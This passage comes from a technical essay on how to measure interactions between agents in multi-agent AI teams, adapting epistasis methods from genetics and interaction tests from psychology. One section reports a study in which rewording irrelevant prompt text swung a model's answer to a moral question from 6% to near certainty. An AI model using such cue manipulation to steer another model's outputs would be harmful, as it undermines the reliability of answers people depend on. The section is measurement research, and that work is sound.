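Geneticists call an interaction synergistic if the double mutant grows more slowly than expected and alleviating if it grows faster. A double mutant with a growth rate of 0.53 would be synergistic under the first three definitions and alleviating under Additive. Under the Min rule, only the more damaging mutation limits growth, as in Bliss's case of poisons that threaten the same organisms. This rule gives the highest expected growth rate of the four, so the most double mutants count as synergistic under it.

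The choice between Min and Product had a large practical effect. Mani and colleagues took 280 pairs of genes from an earlier study of DNA repair and, from the same growth measurements, found 107 synergistic pairs using Min and 37 using Product. An independent laboratory study had used Min to report 71 synergistic interactions among these pairs. The DNA-repair data confirmed 61 of them under Min but only 26 under Product. At the time, 52% of the 13,901 synergistic interactions in a major yeast database came only from studies that used Min.

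To choose between the definitions, Mani and colleagues assumed that most pairs of genes do not interact, so under a good definition, departures from the expected growth should cluster tightly around zero. They examined 296 pairs from a study that randomly sampled genes whose loss slows growth. All four definitions gave statistically indistinguishable results when both mutations were mild, but departures under Min were the furthest from zero when both were moderately harmful.

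The results for severe mutations were less clear. Min came closest to zero in the random sample, whereas Product and Log came closest in the DNA-repair data. Mani and colleagues gave more weight to the DNA-repair data because they suspected that the strains in the random sample had acquired other mutations that compensated for the damage. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

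Their other test checked whether the two genes were already known to share a specific function. Of the pairs each definition classified as alleviating, 11 of 18 shared one under Product and 16 of 26 under Additive, but only one of six did under Min. But Additive predicted a growth rate below zero for 35 pairs tested with a DNA-damaging chemical, so it classified all 35 as alleviating merely because the yeast grew. Mani and colleagues concluded that Product and Log, which never differ by more than 0.02 for harmful mutations, are the best definitions for finding genes that work together. They did not rule out Min for other circumstances.

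*Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (Chitra, Arnold and Raphael, 2025) notes that if the effects of mutations on a cell's chances of surviving and reproducing multiply, their effects on the population's growth rate add. By that theoretical argument, Additive is the right rule for growth rates, even though Product fitted the severe mutations better.

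The assumption that most pairs don't interact is plausible for genes drawn at random from thousands, but it is harder to apply to agents, because a planner and a coder are meant to work on each other's output. The test against outside information is easier to adapt. Evaluators could check which null model's excess failures match the runs whose logs record one agent's mistake entering another agent's work.

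### Multiplying the prediction and subtracting the result

Choosing a multiplicative null model still leaves open how to measure a departure from it. Let f1 and f2 be a team's success rates after one agent or the other has been swapped, and f12 its success rate after both swaps, all as a proportion of the standard team's success rate. The multiplicative measure divides the observed value by the expected one:

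f12 ÷ (f1 × f2)

Many studies of genes and drugs subtract instead:

f12 − f1 × f2

Chitra and colleagues call this formula chimeric because it combines a multiplicative prediction with an additive measure of the departure from that prediction.

For two factors, the ratio and the difference always indicate the same direction. If the observed value is above the expected one, the ratio is greater than 1 and the difference is positive. But two teams can have the same difference and very different ratios. If each swap alone leaves 0.9 of the first team's standard success rate and both together leave 0.71, the difference from the expected 0.81 is −0.10. If the swaps leave 0.4 and 0.5 of the second team's rate and both together leave 0.10, the difference from the expected 0.20 is also −0.10. The ratios are about 0.88 and 0.5, so the first team loses 12% of its expected successes and the second loses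 half.

Subtraction can be reasonable for pairs. The planner and coder's excess of 6.2 points over what independent causes would produce is a chimeric measure, and it suits an operator who counts failures. It is a poor guide for comparing how strongly agents interact in teams with very different success rates.

With three factors the direction can change as well. A three-way interaction is whatever remains after accounting for the single effects and the interactions within each pair. The multiplicative measure is

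(f123 × f1 × f2 × f3) ÷ (f12 × f13 × f23)

and the chimeric measure is

f123 − f1f2f3 − e12f3 − e13f2 − e23f1

where e12 is the chimeric measure for the first pair, f12 − f1f2, and so on. Suppose that swapping any one agent in a team of three leaves 0.80 of the standard success rate, swapping any two leaves 0.50 and swapping all three leaves 0.20. Each pair falls short of its expected 0.64 by 0.14.

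| Measure | Expected after three swaps | Observed 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.50³ ÷ 0.80³ = 0.244 | 18% worse than expected |
| Chimeric | 0.80³ − 3 × 0.14 × 0.80 = 0.176 | 0.024 better than expected |

Although both measures start from a multiplicative model, the three swaps together do more damage than expected by one measure and slightly less by the other. Chitra and colleagues showed with simulations that the multiplicative measure is more trustworthy than the chimeric one. When they generated data with interactions within pairs but none among three factors, the multiplicative measure correctly showed no three-way interaction, while the chimeric measure often showed one.

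They then reanalysed published measurements of yeast with three genes deleted. About 12% of the 7,957 triplets changed category (positive, negative or ambiguous) between the two measures. Most of these only moved into or out of the ambiguous category, and just 10 switched from positive to negative. But 476 interactions were negative only under the multiplicative measure, and their genes shared functions more often than expected by chance. The 91 that were negative only under the chimeric measure showed no such pattern. The measures can disagree much more when more factors interact. For five-way interactions between mutations in one bacterial protein, they had opposite signs more than 60% of the time.

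Ratios become unstable when success is rare. One yeast triplet scored 75 on the multiplicative measure because the triple mutant was over 100 times as fit as one of the double mutants. Chitra and colleagues have biological reasons to think this interaction is real. But if a team succeeds in only one or two of 1,000 runs, a single lucky run can double the ratio, and if the team never succeeds, the ratio may be impossible to calculate.

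### Predicting a vote from uncertain failure rates

All the formulas so far treat each agent's failure rate as known. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) use an interval for each rate instead. They estimate the rate by Bayesian statistics, combining the agent's test results with each of 32 different prior assumptions, and take the lowest and highest estimates as the ends of the interval. The interval reflects uncertainty about the prior but not random variation in the test sample, so it isn't a confidence interval.

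A failure expression then states how the agents' failures combine. For three agents and a voting step it is

P(team fails) = v + (1 − v)Φ

where v is the chance that the voting step itself fails and Φ is the chance that at least two agents fail. However good the agents are, the team can't fail less often than the voting step does.

The method also allows for a cause that makes all three agents fail at once. Its probability is c = γ × pmin, where pmin is the failure rate of the best agent and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that agent's failures due to the common cause. When this cause is absent, each agent fails independently with probability (p − c) ÷ (1 − c), where p is its overall failure rate. For agents that fail in 5%, 10% and 20% of runs, a γ of 0.5 raises the predicted failure rate of a vote from 3.3% to 4.4%. It would also raise the prediction for three backups from 0.1% to 2.5%,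 but lower the prediction for a chain from 31.6% to 28.0%, because fewer runs contain a failure when failures coincide.

Tunctürk and colleagues applied the method to software that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical, such as a warning that it is flammable. Three models read the same saved web pages and voted on each statement. Each model attempted each of the nine chemicals ten times. The estimates assume that 80% of real requests are for chemicals with two or more hazard statements, and that the voting step fails once in 1,000 requests.

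| | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, measured | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The predicted and measured intervals overlap, which gives the method some support, although both come from the same runs. The vote did slightly better than predicted. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, we would expect them to fail together in about three of 70 runs on chemicals with several hazards, but they never did.

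Gemini's failures all came from one of the seven chemicals, and Qwen's came from three others. If Gemini's chemical had been picked at random from the seven, it would have missed Qwen's three with a probability of 4/7, so these results don't show that the models compensated for each other. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted chemicals instead of runs, the predicted interval for the vote widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%, which overlaps with the interval for the best model alone.

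If Gemini's one difficult chemical had been among Qwen's three, the two models would have outvoted GPT-5-mini on about 10% of the runs with several hazards. The common-cause term can't represent this, because it covers only failures that all three models share, and GPT-5-mini, the best model, hardly ever failed. Raising γ from 0 to 1 therefore moves the upper end of the predicted interval only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The method would need a separate common cause for each pair of models to cover overlap between the two weaker ones.

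The voting step has a larger effect. If it failed on 5% of requests, the predicted interval would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

The failure expression was only approximate. It counts any two failures as a failure of the vote, but when two models omit different hazard statements, each statement still gets two votes and the vote succeeds. In the one run where the vote failed, a server error had lost Gemini's answer. The software then required the two remaining models to agree, so an omission by either one was enough to make the vote fail. The formula for a vote didn't apply to that run because the team was working as a chain.

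## Estimating the scale before testing for interaction

Adding differences and multiplying success rates both fix the scale before anyone has collected data. Many geneticists prefer to estimate the scale from the data. They suspect that the effects of single mutations often add up on an unmeasured quantity, and that the measured trait depends on that quantity. If the relationship is nonlinear, adding the measured effects gives wrong predictions even when no two mutations interact.

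A team of agents could behave the same way. Suppose a cheaper planner and a cheaper coder each add three errors to a program, whichever agents they work with, and a reviewing agent can usually repair up to four. Either downgrade alone does little harm. Together they add six errors, more than the reviewer can usually repair, and the failure rate jumps. The effects are additive if we count errors but interact strongly if we count failed runs. The operator loses the same number of runs either way, but the distinction matters when choosing a fix. Better communication between the planner and the coder would achieve nothing, while a better reviewer would remove most of the excess failures.

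Geneticists call this pattern global epistasis. In symbols, the hidden trait is

T = t0 + t1x1 + t2x2 + …

where each x is 1 if the experimenter has made that change and 0 otherwise. The measured outcome is g(T), where g is a curve that always rises or always falls. Specific epistasis is an interaction in the hidden trait itself, which adds a term such as t12x1x2. The aim is to estimate g, undo the bend and look for specific epistasis in what remains. The idea is old. According to Carlson, Andrews and Simons (2025), in *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics*, the geneticist R. A. Fisher used the term "metrical bias" for interactions that come from a poor choice of scale, and supposed that a suitable transformation could often remove them.

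### Why four cells are not enough

The planner and coder's four failure rates were 2%, 6%, 8% and 18%. The fourth roots of these numbers are 1.19, 1.57, 1.68 and 2.06. On this scale the cheaper planner adds 0.38 beside either coder, the cheaper coder adds 0.49 beside either planner, and the interaction has vanished. But the four rates can't show whether the fourth root reflects how the team really works or is just a formula that happens to remove the contrast. Some rising curve will do the same for any 2×2 table in which each downgrade raises the failure rate beside both partners. (If a change harms one team and helps another, no rising curve can remove the reversal.)

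A larger design helps because a single curve has to fit every team. Suppose a team has five roles, each filled by a standard or a cheaper model, which gives 32 possible teams. The additive part of the statistical model needs only six numbers, a starting value and five effects, which leaves plenty of data to estimate the curve and test whether it fits. If the effects are additive apart from the curve, any two teams with the same total on the hidden trait must fail equally often, whichever agents were swapped. If two such teams fail in 15% and 40% of runs, no curve can explain the difference.

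### Tukey's test for a bend

The statistician John Tukey devised a test for this kind of bend in 1949. It suits tables with two factors, such as these invented failure rates for three planners and three coders:

| | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner A** | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| **Planner B** | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| **Planner C** | 4% | 8% | 16% |

The average of the nine rates is 5.4%. Teams with planner C average 3.9 points above it, and so do teams with coder C. Adding both effects to the average predicts 13.2% for the team that has both, which is 2.8 points below its actual rate. Tukey's test compares each such remainder with the product of the two effects divided by the overall average, here 3.9 × 3.9 ÷ 5.4, which is also 2.8. The two numbers match for all nine teams, so a plot of one against the other is a straight line with a slope of 1.

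A slope of zero would mean no bend of this kind. Otherwise, one minus the slope suggests what power to raise the rates to before adding effects. Here that power is zero, which by convention means taking logarithms, and the logarithms of these rates add exactly.

The test uses one degree of freedom. A 3×3 table has four for interaction, so three remain for any interaction that the bend doesn't explain. Jiang and colleagues' 16 pairings have nine, so eight would remain. A 2×2 table has only one, so none would remain.

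### Fitting the curve in five steps

Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, extended the approach to interactions among many mutations. They first simulated five mutations whose effects added exactly. They then passed the totals through a curve that levelled off and analysed the results as if there were no curve. The analysis found interactions among up to four mutations, although the simulation contained none.

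Their method works as follows.

1. Estimate each mutation's average effect over all combinations of the others, and add up these averages to predict the outcome for every combination. In a 2×2 table such averages always reproduce the last cell, but with 32 cells the predictions can be badly wrong.
2. Plot the observed outcomes against the predictions. A bend in the scale makes the points follow a curve, while specific interactions scatter them around it.
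3. Fit a curve to the points. Sailer and Harms used a power transform, observed = [(predicted + A)^λ − 1] ÷ [λ × GM^(λ−1)] + B, where A and B shift the curve and GM is the geometric mean of the shifted predictions. If λ is 1 the curve is a straight line, if it is below 1 the curve flattens, and if it is above 1 the curve steepens.
4. Run the observed outcomes backwards through the curve, which puts them on a scale where the average effects roughly add.
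5. Estimate the interactions on the new scale, and repeat the analysis with simulated measurement error to see which of them chance could explain.

In a simulation with both a bend and real interactions, the estimates closely matched the true values (R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). Without the correction, R² was 0.24.

Sailer and Harms then reanalysed seven published datasets, each covering every combination of five or six genetic changes. Three datasets had a flattening curve, two had a steepening one and two were roughly straight. After the correction, all seven still had significant interactions among four or more changes. Interactions among three or more accounted for between 2.2% and 31.0% of the variation, averaging 12.7%. These figures may not be typical, because Sailer and Harms chose datasets in which earlier studies had reported such interactions.

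Even so, the correction changed which interactions appeared. In data on an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics, six of 27 interaction estimates changed sign, and two large pairwise interactions shrank to almost nothing. The original study had called both important for the enzyme's evolution. It had ranked the variants by the antibiotic dose they withstood, then assigned them fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution. The fitted curve recovered that exponential, so the two interactions probably came from the scoring. A benchmark that converts agents' results into points could create interactions in the same way.

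In another dataset, on proteins binding to DNA, the pairwise estimates barely changed (R² of 0.95 between the two analyses), but the three-way estimates changed a great deal (R² of 0.43). This suggests that using the wrong scale can make claims about interactions among three or more agents especially unreliable.

### Estimating the curve and the effects together

The averages in the first step come from a model that assumes there is no bend. Park, Metzger and Thornton, in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, object that a curve fitted to those averages can't be the true one, and that undoing the curve magnifies noise near its flat ends. On the log-odds scale, for example, an error of one percentage point moves a rate of 50% by 0.04 but can move a rate of 98% by 0.70. Many evaluators want to study agents that rarely fail, and the noise problem is worst for those agents.

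Later methods avoid it by estimating the curve and the effects at the same time. Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin (2018), in *Inferring the shape of global epistasis*, let the curve take almost any shape that only rises or only falls. They found strong bends in all three proteins they studied. In some, the bend and the additive effects explained virtually all the measured variation, while others also had substantial specific interactions. Park and colleagues used a simple S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling, which would suit failure rates well. *MoCHI*, a method based on neural networks, estimates the curve and the specific interactions together. One test of MoCHI used measurements of how human cells process 3,072 variants of a stretch of RNA.

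A bend in the scale can also make a few real interactions look like many. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) simulated a hidden trait with a few interactions, and an exponential curve turned them into many in the measured outcome. An evaluator who finds interactions between most pairs of agents should therefore suspect the scale before concluding that each pair has its own problem.

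### Logistic regression

Logistic regression resembles these models because it adds effects on one scale and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. But the method fixes the curve in advance instead of estimating it. For the planner and coder, the model is

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b0 + b1G + b2E + b3GE

where G and E again mark the cheaper planner and the cheaper coder. The coefficient b3 measures interaction in log-odds. From the four failure rates it comes to −0.21, although the contrast in failure rates is +6 points.

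Ai and Norton showed in 2003 that the interaction coefficient in a logistic model, here b3, isn't the interaction in probabilities. The two can have opposite signs, and testing whether b3 is zero doesn't test the contrast. Even a model with b3 set to zero implies an interaction in probabilities, and its size depends on the reference rate. The table applies the planner's and coder's separate effects (odds ratios of 3.13 and 4.26) to three reference rates.

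| Reference team | Cheaper planner | Cheaper coder | Both, if log-odds add | Contrast in failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 0.62% | 0.85% | 2.60% | +1.3 points |
| 2.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 21.4% | +9.4 points |
| 40.0% | 67.6% | 74.0% | 89.9% | −11.7 points |

An evaluator who wants to count extra failures can still use logistic regression, but has to convert its predictions back into failure rates and calculate the contrast from those.

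### False positives from the wrong model

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, measured how often using the wrong model produces false interactions. For each set of conditions, they simulated 10,000 datasets of yes-or-no outcomes from a logistic model with two continuous predictors, x and z, and no interaction term. They then fitted a linear model to each dataset and counted how often the interaction was significant.

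When about half the outcomes were "yes", the linear model gave false positives at roughly the intended rate of 5%. When about 88% were, it gave far too many, and larger samples made the problem worse. Robust standard errors can't help, because the estimate itself is biased. Expanding the logistic curve as a series shows why. It contains the term

−(1/8) × b0b1b2xz

although the model has no product of x and z. The linear model reports this term as an interaction. The term disappears when b0 is zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50% at the average values of x and z. Logistic regression kept to the 5% rate throughout.

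The choice of model can affect whether a study finds an interaction. Domingue and colleagues cite work on depression by Coleman and colleagues (2020), who found a significant interaction between genetic risk and trauma with a linear model but not with logistic regression.

The results are weaker evidence against adding differences than they may seem. Domingue and colleagues call these findings false because they define interaction as a product term in the model that generated the data. But the simulated probabilities do interact, as Ai and Norton's point implies. In a 2×2 design, the linear model's product term is the interaction contrast, so it estimates without bias the excess failures that an operator counts.

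Logistic regression also had an advantage in these simulations because the data came from a logistic model. If two downgrades were independent causes of failure, the planner and coder's combined rate would be 11.8%. Logistic regression predicts 21.4%, so with enough runs it too would detect an interaction.

### Prompt cues that add in log-odds

*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) suggests that log-odds may sometimes be a good scale, though it concerns cues in the prompt of a single language model, not teams of agents. Models chose between two answers after reading irrelevant text. In one version, they read a list of ten animals and then said whether they preferred the number 5 or 7. Other versions varied the typos or wording of a story, or the contents of a data record.

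The study ran 12,000 random prompts for each of 16 models and 12 combinations of text and question. It calculated the log-odds of the two answers directly from the model's output probabilities, which avoids sampling error. A statistical model that added the effects of the separate cues explained a median of about 75% of the variation in log-odds on new prompts, with a range of roughly 30% to 99%.

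To measure how much interactions contributed, they gave each of ten places in the list two possible animals and ran all 1,024 combinations. If the two animals in each place are coded as −1 and +1, any pattern of results can be written as a sum of terms, one for each subset of places. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by the codes for the places in that subset. The squared coefficients, excluding the constant, add up to the total variance. The sum of the squares for single places is the part of the variance due to main effects, the sum for pairs is the part due to pairwise interactions, and so on.

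They repeated this with 16 sets of animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, main effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance on average, pairs for another 9.5% and all larger groups for 3.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, main effects and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. Lists of 12 and 14 animals gave a similar pattern.

Effects that add in log-odds can still have a surprising combined effect on probability. By rewording six sentences of an irrelevant story, Boix-Adsera and Tessler raised the probability that Qwen3-8B would answer "yes" to a moral question from 6% to 99.93%. If the six changes contributed equally in log-odds, each alone would have raised it only to about 25%. An evaluator who tested the changes one at a time and added the differences in probability would badly underestimate the joint effect of at least the first few, even though the changes don't interact in log-odds.

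Interactions can matter even when they explain a small share of the variance. In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) simulated mutations whose three-way interactions had the same total size as their single effects. Adding the three-way terms to the model only slightly increased the variance it explained. In a team, one disastrous combination of agents out of 1,024 possible combinations would also contribute little to the total variance.

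### Choosing the scale by measurement theory

A rival view in genetics holds that researchers don't need to fit a curve, because the type of effect measure already determines the null model. Under the rule of effect propagation, the null model must add effects measured as differences and multiply effects measured as fold changes. Under the rule of irrelevant effects, the conclusion about interaction must stay the same under every permissible change of scale. A null model that multiplied temperatures would break this rule, because Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and researchers could find an interaction on one scale but not on the other.

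These rules prevent real mistakes, such as measuring effects as ratios and then adding them, but they don't determine which scale to use for agents. We can describe the cheaper planner's effect as 4 extra points or as a tripling, and effect propagation then gives a prediction of 12% or 24%, respectively, for the two downgrades together. Differences and ratios of failure rates both make sense, and the other rule doesn't help us choose between them, because a failure rate is one count divided by another and has no units to change.

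The case against fitting a scale is stronger when theory supplies one, as it does for binding free energy but not for agents' failures. Dupic and colleagues object that many of the protein datasets Park and colleagues reanalysed contain measurements of this energy, and that transforming the data further may distort them.

### Curves that absorb real interactions

The main objection to estimating the scale is that a flexible curve can hide the interactions the evaluator wants to find. Sailer and Harms concede that a sufficiently complicated polynomial would attribute all the variation to the scale and none to interaction. They recommend choosing the simplest curve that fits and using standard statistical tests to check whether a more complicated one fits enough better to justify its extra parameters.

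That advice helps with a curve that is too flexible, but real interactions can also produce a smooth, simple bend. Dupic and colleagues simulated 12 mutations with additive effects, four pairwise interactions and no bend in the scale. The outcomes still followed a curve when plotted against additive predictions, and it looked just like one caused by the instrument's measurement limit. Correcting for it would have hidden the four interactions and made the estimates of the single effects worse.

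They chose conditions that favoured this result. All four interactions pointed in the same direction, each was about five times the size of a typical single effect, and they involved only four of the 12 mutations. Teams of agents could easily meet similar conditions, though. A weak coordinator that works with all the other agents might have a harmful interaction with each of them, and someone fitting a curve could mistake these interactions for a general bend.

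Before transforming any data, Dupic and colleagues recommend asking whether the effects should add in theory, whether the outcomes are within the experiment's measurable range, whether a specific interaction explains the bend, and whether the transformation makes the model simpler. In their own antibody data, a logistic transformation removed the bend but hardly simplified the model, and many of the variants at the two ends of the curve shared particular mutations. An evaluator can check for a similar pattern by listing the teams with the highest failure rates and seeing whether one agent appears in most of them.

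Another option is to test for specific interactions without fitting a curve. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) notes that a curve that always rises keeps outcomes in the same order, so it can change the size of an effect but not its direction. Carlson and colleagues built a test on this fact. If five coders differ only on one hidden trait, they should rank in the same order with every planner, apart from chance. The test flags pairs whose rank differs from the expected one by more than measurement error can explain.

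In simulations, the test detected weak interactions less often than a method that estimated the curve, but the gap narrowed when the measurements were noisy. Applied to two proteins that bind to each other, it mostly picked out pairs of positions that touch. However, the test can't detect an interaction that leaves the rankings unchanged, and it gives false positives when performance depends on two hidden traits. Carlson and colleagues showed these false positives with a protein that has to fold before it can bind, so its performance depends on two energies. An agent's failures could likewise depend on both the quality of its plans and the length of its messages, so the coder that works best with one planner might not work best with another.

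Researchers still debate intensely how to fit the hidden trait, according to *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025). Where possible, Dupic and colleagues would measure the bend directly instead of inferring it from the data under test. In the example with the reviewing agent, an evaluator could insert one, two, three or more known errors into working programs and record how often each number of errors leads to failure. Neither the planner nor the coder would take part in these runs, so an interaction between them couldn't affect the resulting curve.

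## Accepting only interactions that no change of scale removes

An evaluator who can't measure the curve and doesn't trust an estimate of it can use a stricter rule that doesn't require the curve. The rule assumes only that a higher failure rate means more of some underlying problem, such as errors in a program. The evaluator accepts an interaction only if it remains under every change of scale that keeps the results in the same order.

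Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued for this rule in memory research. In a hypothetical experiment, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, and their success rate falls further in one condition than in another. A researcher would probably conclude that forgetting is faster in that condition. But psychologists use success rates as evidence of how much information remains in memory, and nobody knows exactly how the two are related. Loftus drew four rising curves to show possible relationships. With two of them, information was lost faster in the condition where the success rate fell further. With the third, it was lost equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth, more slowly in that condition.

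### Removable and non-removable interactions

The planner and coder's interaction fails this standard because taking fourth roots of their failure rates removes it. The new scale doesn't need a formula. Replacing the four rates with scores of 0, 1, 1.2 and 2.2 keeps their order and also removes the interaction, since the cheaper planner then adds 1 with either coder and the cheaper coder adds 1.2 with either planner. Psychologists call such an interaction removable.

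Now suppose that the team with two cheaper models fails in only 5% of runs:

| | Standard coder | Cheaper coder |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard planner** | 2% | 8% |
| **Cheaper planner** | 6% | 5% |

Switching to the cheaper planner raises the failure rate from 2% to 6% with the standard coder but lowers it from 8% to 5% with the cheaper coder. On any scale f that gives higher scores to higher failure rates, f(6%) − f(2%) is therefore positive and f(5%) − f(8%) is negative. The effects of planner and coder would add only if these differences were equal, so no such scale removes the interaction.

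In a 2×2 table without ties, an interaction is non-removable exactly when at least one factor's effect changes direction. *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data* (Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues, 2017) shows that, of the 24 possible orders of four different values, 16 prove an interaction and the other 8 are compatible with effects that add.

### Sign epistasis

Geneticists call such a reversal sign epistasis, meaning that a mutation helps or harms depending on which other mutations are present. If the effects of both mutations reverse, it is reciprocal sign epistasis. The table above is an example, because the cheaper coder also does harm beside the standard planner (2% to 8%) and helps beside the cheaper one (6% to 5%). If the last cell were 7%, only the planner's effect would reverse.

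Some studies use the term "sign epistasis" more loosely. *Positive epistasis drives clavulanic acid resistance in double mutant libraries* examined a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. It reported negative sign epistasis in 53.5% of its results at 37 °C, but it counted every harmful double mutant in which at least one of the mutations was beneficial alone. By that rule, a pair of mutations with effects of +1 and −3 alone and −2 together would count, even though the effects simply add. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they compared every team with the standard team. To find a reversal, they need to compare teams that differ by one agent.

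With three agents, an interaction can be non-removable even if no agent's effect ever reverses. Crona (2020), in *Rank orders and signed interactions in evolutionary biology*, gives a numerical example for mutations, and a similar one can be built for a planner, a coder and a reviewer. Suppose replacing any agent with a cheaper one always raises the team's failure rate, whatever the other agents are. With a standard reviewer, the team fails in 6% of runs if only the planner is cheaper and 8% if only the coder is. With a cheaper reviewer, those rates are 15% and 12%. If the effects added on some scale, the downgrade that did more damage with one reviewer would also do more damage with the other. Here, downgrading the coder does more damage with the standard reviewer and downgrading the planner does more with the cheaper one, so the effects can't add on any scale.

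This situation is not unusual. Eight teams can finish in 384 orders in which no single downgrade reverses its effect, and Crona found that only 96 of these are compatible with additive effects. Bacteria adapting to methanol are a real example. If the published measurements are exact, none of four mutations ever reversed its effect, but exchanging one mutation for another helped some bacteria and harmed others.

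Crona and colleagues also found a simple test for a three-way interaction that no change of scale can remove. To apply it to agents, we rank the eight teams from highest to lowest failure rate and label each "even" or "odd" by its number of downgraded agents. We then count the labels from the top of the list down. If one label's count never falls behind the other's, the order alone proves a three-way interaction. This happens in 40% of all possible orders.

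### Larger tables

With three or more planners and coders, we can learn more from the order of the results. The numbers below come from Loftus, who used them as success rates in a memory experiment, but here they are failure rates.

| | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner P** | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| **Planner Q** | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| **Planner R** | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom, so nothing reverses. But if some scale made each team's score the sum of a number for its planner and a number for its coder, then R + B > Q + C, because 70% is more than 65%, and Q + A > P + B, because 45% is more than 35%. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling Q and B gives R + A > P + C. But the team of R and A fails in 50% of runs and the team of P and C in 55%, so no such scale exists. If P and C failed in 40% of runs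 instead, the interaction would be removable.

This check, called double cancellation, comes from conjoint measurement, a theory of when the order of results is enough to justify an additive scale. Loftus counted one check for each choice of three rows and three columns, so a table with four models in each role has 16 checks.

The argument treats the rates as exact, but with real data the order of two close rates may be due to chance. Dunn and Anderson (2024), in *The monotonic linear model*, point out that researchers had no statistical procedure for deciding whether, or to what extent, an interaction is removable. They think this is a major reason few researchers adopted Loftus's ideas, and provide a procedure based on conjoint measurement.

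Knowing only whether the curve flattens or steepens can also help. If the failure rate rises with some hidden damage but levels off as the damage grows, Loftus's analysis implies that the planner and coder's excess of 6 points is real, because a flattening curve would have shrunk it. If the curve steepens instead, it could account for the entire excess. The S-shaped curve of logistic regression steepens at failure rates below 50%, where most safety evaluators work.

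### The smallest effect in a 2×2 table

Main effects can also disappear under a change of scale. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) shows that the smallest of the three effects in a 2×2 table, whether a main effect or the interaction, is always uninterpretable if the scale is unknown.

We compare the two agents' main effects with half the interaction contrast. The planner's main effect is half the sum of its two separate effects, and half the contrast is half the difference between them. A sum is larger in size than a difference exactly when both numbers have the same sign. So if neither agent's effect changes sign, half the contrast must be smaller in size than both main effects.

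In the original table, the main effects are 7 and 9 points and the interaction is 3, so the interaction is the doubtful one. If the last cell is 5% instead, the interaction is −3.5 points, the coder's main effect is 2.5 and the planner's is only 0.5. Concluding that the cheaper planner does harm on average would then be unsafe, because rescaling failure rates of 2%, 5%, 6% and 8% to scores of 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 reduces its average effect to zero.

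Garcia-Marques and colleagues therefore advise researchers who want to demonstrate an interaction to keep at least one main effect small. Replacing good models with cheap ones makes both main effects large. An evaluator could instead swap two planners from different developers that fail about equally often. If one planner works better with the first coder and the other works better with the second, no change of scale can remove the interaction. However, this experiment wouldn't show how much damage cheap models do together.

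### Testing for a reversal

An apparent reversal can also be due to chance. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, describe the most widely used test for reversals, which Gail and Simon published in 1985. With two groups, the test detects a reversal only if the effects are in opposite directions and each is significant on its own. Its p-value is the one-sided p-value of the weaker effect.

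Suppose an evaluator runs each team in the table with the 5% cell 500 times. The cheaper planner adds 4 points beside the standard coder (standard error 1.2) and removes 3 points beside the cheaper coder (standard error 1.6, p = 0.027). An evaluator who would also have accepted a reversal by the coder has two chances of a false positive and should test each at 2.5%, so this result just misses significance. The ordinary interaction contrast in the same data is −7 points (standard error 2.0), which is highly significant, because a departure from additivity takes less data to show than a reversal.

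With more than two coders, the evaluator can separately test the hypotheses that the cheaper planner never helps and that it never does harm. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) explains that there is evidence of a reversal only if the data reject both.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

People who warn that safe agents can be dangerous together usually have a different pattern in mind. Suppose that each downgrade alone leaves the failure rate at exactly 2%, and both together raise it to 18%. On any scale f that preserves order, the contrast is

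f(18%) − f(2%) − f(2%) + f(2%) = f(18%) − f(2%)

which is always positive. This interaction is non-removable, although neither agent's effect reverses. But if each downgrade alone raises the rate to 2.1%, scores of 0 for 2%, 1 for 2.1% and 2 for 18% make the effects add perfectly. A tenth of a percentage point decides whether the interaction counts.

Loftus classed such exact ties as non-removable. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call them "borderline nonremovable", because no experiment can show that two rates are exactly equal. A non-significant difference may only mean that the study was too small, or that the task was so easy or so hard that every condition scored about the same. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, judging 31 by eye because the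 articles didn't report enough tests. Four were clearly non-removable, 20 were removable and 42 were borderline.

Synthetic lethality is a well-known version of the pattern in genetics, in which two mutations together kill a cell but neither does so alone. According to *Synthetic lethality in lung cancer and translation to clinical therapies*, Calvin Bridges first described it in fruit flies in 1922, and Theodore Dobzhansky named it in 1946.

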